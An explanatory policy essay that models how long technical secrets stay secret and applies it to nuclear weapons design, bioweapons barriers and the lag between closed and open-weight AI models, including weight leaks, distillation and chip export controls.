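The length of a legal restriction is a poor measure of how long information stays secret, because the restriction can remain in force after the information is widely known. According to a 1980 report to the U.S. Congress, the number of secrecy orders on inventions rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, while an emergency provision kept old orders in force without review.

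### A model of how secrets escape

Suppose that insiders leak a secret, or spies steal it, at a combined rate of *L* a year. Suppose also that *n* outside groups are capable of rediscovering it, and that each does so at a rate of *r* a year. If these rates never change and the events are independent, the chance that the fact is still secret after *t* years is

exp(−(*L* + *nr*)*t*)

Its half-life, the time until that chance falls to one half, is ln 2/(*L* + *nr*), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

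In a field with two capable rivals, where *L* is 0.02 and *r* is 0.05, the total rate is 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12 a year, so the half-life is about 5.8 years. In a field with 20 capable groups, where *L* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.3, the total rate is 6.1 a year and the half-life is about 41 days.

Nobody has measured these rates, so the examples only illustrate how the half-life depends on them. If the government in the first example stopped every leak, the half-life would rise from 5.8 years to 6.9. In the crowded field, stopping every leak would add less than a day, because rivals would find the fact for themselves. Halving the number of capable groups would add far more, raising the half-life to about 82 days.

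In 1970, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, gave an estimate that falls between the two examples. It concluded that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years, and that it was more reasonable to assume others would learn it in as little as one. If a secret has an even chance of lasting each year, its chance of lasting five years is about 3 per cent (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03). According to a history in the Federation of American Scientists' secrecy library, the task force's reasons included independent discovery, though opinions on the matter differ.

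The task force relied on its members' judgement rather than a count of cases, and half the secrets in the table lasted at least five years. Still, it sensibly concluded that the government could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent, partly by keeping things secret for less time, according to FAS's *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*. The members even thought complete openness might do the country more good than harm, but they considered it impractical.

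### Where the model goes wrong

The model's least realistic assumption is that the rates stay constant. When IBM researchers found differential cryptanalysis in 1974, hardly anyone outside government was studying codes, but by 1990 academics all over the world were. Rediscovery usually becomes more likely as the surrounding science advances, so a secret may be safer than the formula implies in its early years and less safe later.

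Capable groups are not independent either, because they read the same papers and use similar tools. Several may therefore be ready to make a discovery at about the same time. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing new models. Hints also reach everyone at once. After Hiroshima, every physicist knew that a bomb was possible, and every codebreaker learned from the companies' announcement in December 2026 that there were weaknesses to find.

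The leak rate rises with the number of people who know the secret, so any managed access scheme gets riskier as it admits more people. If 50 organisations each had a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking something (an invented figure), *L* would be 0.5 and the half-life about 1.4 years, ignoring rediscovery. With 200 organisations, the half-life would fall to about four months. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing a powerful hacking model with vetted defenders, grew by roughly that much within a few months.

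Finally, in the model, a fact is either secret or not. In practice, a rival that rediscovers something may keep it secret too, as the Soviet Union did with the principle of the hydrogen bomb. The rediscovery ends the protection against that rival government, but protection against terrorists may last until somebody publishes.

### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

The formula covers only the first delay. Without the second, nuclear weapons would have spread quickly once the main ideas became known. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine.

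In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear bomb from public sources alone. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory chose three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. They had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a complete one on 14 December 1966, after about two and a half years.

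According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, the designers believed that their bomb would work without a test but saw no way to do the same for a hydrogen bomb. The archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025) reports the laboratory's conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

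This is strong evidence that secrecy about basic bomb design was not what held most countries back, but it doesn't prove that three graduates could make a bomb. *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, points out that they never built anything, and that assembling a device without killing oneself is a separate problem. When the graduates wanted the result of an experiment, they also had a committee of laboratory staff to describe it to, who supplied an answer. A real country would have had to do the experiments.

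A country building the bomb designed in the Nth Country Experiment would also have needed plutonium. According to the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's own report, a country that wants a few bombs has two technical problems, making the material and designing the weapon. The experiment tested only the design problem. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003) describes access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to proliferation, but still says governments should be extremely cautious about releasing design information.

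Fissile material works well as a chokepoint because producing it takes large plants, years of work and equipment that few companies sell. Other governments can watch for all of these. Even if a country obtains a weapon design, its rivals therefore still have years to notice and respond.

### What designers could not write down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi put more weight on tacit knowledge. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who said that equations and computer programs could not settle every question. The designers relied on judgement, which they had learned from colleagues and from seeing how earlier designs performed in tests.

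The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that built nuclear weapons later. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and several British scientists had worked on the bomb themselves. Both countries still had to work out much of it again, which MacKenzie and Spinardi take as a sign that the written information left out something important.

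The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the programme had to wait for plutonium. Its first production reactor started in 1948, and its first test followed in August 1949. The Nth Country designers also produced a design without any contact with experienced designers, but only on paper. Much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is needed to make a weapon that works and to know that it will work. The two findings are consistent if tacit knowledge matters less for designing a simple bomb than for building or improving one.

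Neither explanation accounts for everything, because Japan and Germany could have overcome both obstacles long ago and chose not to. Treaties and American promises of protection also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, so the nuclear record probably makes material controls look more effective than they are alone.

### The same question in biology

Biology has no real equivalent of plutonium, because a pathogen copies itself. Someone who obtains a small sample can grow more, and someone who has only the genetic sequence can order pieces of DNA. Screening those orders helps, but a buyer could avoid it by making the DNA with their own synthesiser, which is much easier to buy than a reactor.

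Skill has therefore mattered more. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building and infected nobody, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet plant that took several years to produce anthrax successfully, although it had written instructions and staff from an existing plant.

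These cases suggest that publishing a paper on a dangerous virus does not immediately enable a terrorist to make it. They are less reassuring about a trained virologist, who already has many of the skills. Better advice could also prevent mistakes that come from a lack of knowledge rather than poor technique, such as Aum's choice of strain and some of the novices' mistakes in the 2025 laboratory trial.

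### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

For AI, the closest available measure of how long secrecy lasts is the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. Epoch AI calculated this lag for each day from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many tests, and found an average of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better. When it required the open model to have a higher score, the lag was six months.

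The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Companies that build closed models also leave some of their best ones unreleased.

Because most of the leading open models are Chinese, the gap between American and Chinese models is largely the same as the gap between closed and open ones. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was only about two months. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests beforehand and some of them were private.

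*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that two open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier at hacking. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, a lag of six to seven months on hacking for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the two figures do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

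| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open models and the best closed ones, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

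When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, some people thought China had closed the AI gap with the US. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at one kind of programming, contradicting estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, a difference in scores that can't be converted into months.

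Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski add that it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. The lag therefore depends on the skill, and a government that wants to protect a lead in hacking should measure hacking, because a chatbot ranking could be badly misleading.

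These lags also show a weakness in the model, which assumes that escapes are random. With an average lag of six months, it would give a 15 per cent chance that an equally good open AI model appears within a month and a 14 per cent chance that none appears within a year. Both are much less likely than that, because developers catch up fairly steadily. Planners can therefore expect a restriction on a frontier model's abilities to be fairly dependable for a few months and to achieve very little after that.

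### Weights, insights and outputs escape differently

Another company won't rediscover a particular model's weights, because its own training run produces different numbers. Outsiders can get the weights only if someone leaks or steals them, which can happen quickly when many people have copies. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

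Good security could keep a company's model weights private for years. But if rivals publish the weights of a similarly capable model in four to eight months, that security protects the public mainly until then, because afterward a thief would have little that others could not download.

Once weights are public, the second delay is short. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for an ordinary gaming computer matched frontier performance within a year. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

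Others can learn an algorithmic insight from leaks or from staff who change jobs, or they can rediscover it themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model that also reasoned at length, with a paper describing its method. OpenAI's release probably helped DeepSeek by showing that the approach worked.

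Developers of open models had the method behind o1, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that their models had still not caught up with o1 on a set of unusual programming tasks after eleven months. Scher stresses that new ideas need to be tested on large computers, which may help explain such delays. An insight can therefore become public within months but take a poorly equipped group much longer to use.

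**Outputs** are the hardest to contain because companies sell them. Developers can train one model on another's answers, which is called **distillation**. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a project in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training a Chinese model. Distillation can pass on particular skills, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does.

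People disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters, in an investigation carried by AsiaOne, that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering and data. Some evidence suggests that blocking distillation works. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said American companies' defences helped to delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). Z.AI did not respond.

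A single dangerous answer differs from a general skill because one user can post it for everyone. If ten million people use a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance each year of getting the answer out and publishing it, *L* is 10 and the half-life is about 25 days. The company can then repair its filter, but the answer stays public, so output filters are better at making misuse inconvenient than at keeping a fact secret.

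### Do chips play the part of plutonium?

Advanced chips resemble fissile material in some useful ways. Few companies can make them, and a large training run needs so many that a government might notice it. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. The rule could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

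So a shortage of chips can lengthen the lag by months, whereas a shortage of plutonium has held some countries back for decades. One reason is that physics sets how much fissile material a bomb needs, while researchers keep reducing how much computing a model needs. The computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, according to an estimate in the draft treaty on superintelligence. Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. That is the company's own comparison, but even a smaller saving would partly make up for having fewer chips.

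Chips are also reusable, and people can rent them over the internet, which they cannot do with plutonium. Millions of ordinary businesses need chips, so a rule strict enough to stop every dangerous project would also stop many harmless ones. Like the American restrictions on centrifuge work in the 1960s, chip controls give other countries a reason to develop their own supply. Experts make this point in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), although they think the controls are limiting China's access for now.

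The comparison between chips and fissile material fails almost completely for running a finished model. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, people around the world can use the model without repeating the expensive training run. A government that relies on controlling chips has to act before the weights are published.

### Does AI erode tacit knowledge?

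AI has already replaced much of the skill that attackers used to need for work done on a computer. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and AISI estimates that the same attack would take an expert about 20 hours. Anyone with suitable hardware can now download part of that expertise, which takes people years of practice to develop. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so a well-run company would be a harder target. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking when it was released, to be significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

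In biology the evidence is mixed. AI made little measurable difference to novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, though newer models no longer give some of the bad advice that held the novices back. A model can explain a procedure and suggest why it failed, but a person still has to carry it out. Laboratory robots could change this, and firms that run automated experiments for hire would then be a sensible place to check customers.

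AI would mostly make nuclear weapons easier to design, which is a smaller barrier than obtaining the material for them. The Nth Country designers relied on a library in 1966, and a chatbot might have saved them time but could not have supplied plutonium. AI might one day help engineer enrichment plants, which would be more serious, but a country would still have to build them where others could see.

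AI development also depends on tacit knowledge. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, and the skills needed to advance it are rare. If a company's model weights are stolen today, most of that expertise stays with the company. This protection will shrink as models do more of the research, because a thief could use the stolen model to do capable research work, running as many copies as the available chips allow.

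MacKenzie and Spinardi drew the hopeful conclusion that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons, part of the knowledge would disappear as experienced designers retired without training successors. The skill in an open-weight model does not disappear this way, because someone who keeps a copy can run it twenty years later, even if nobody remembers how its developers trained it.
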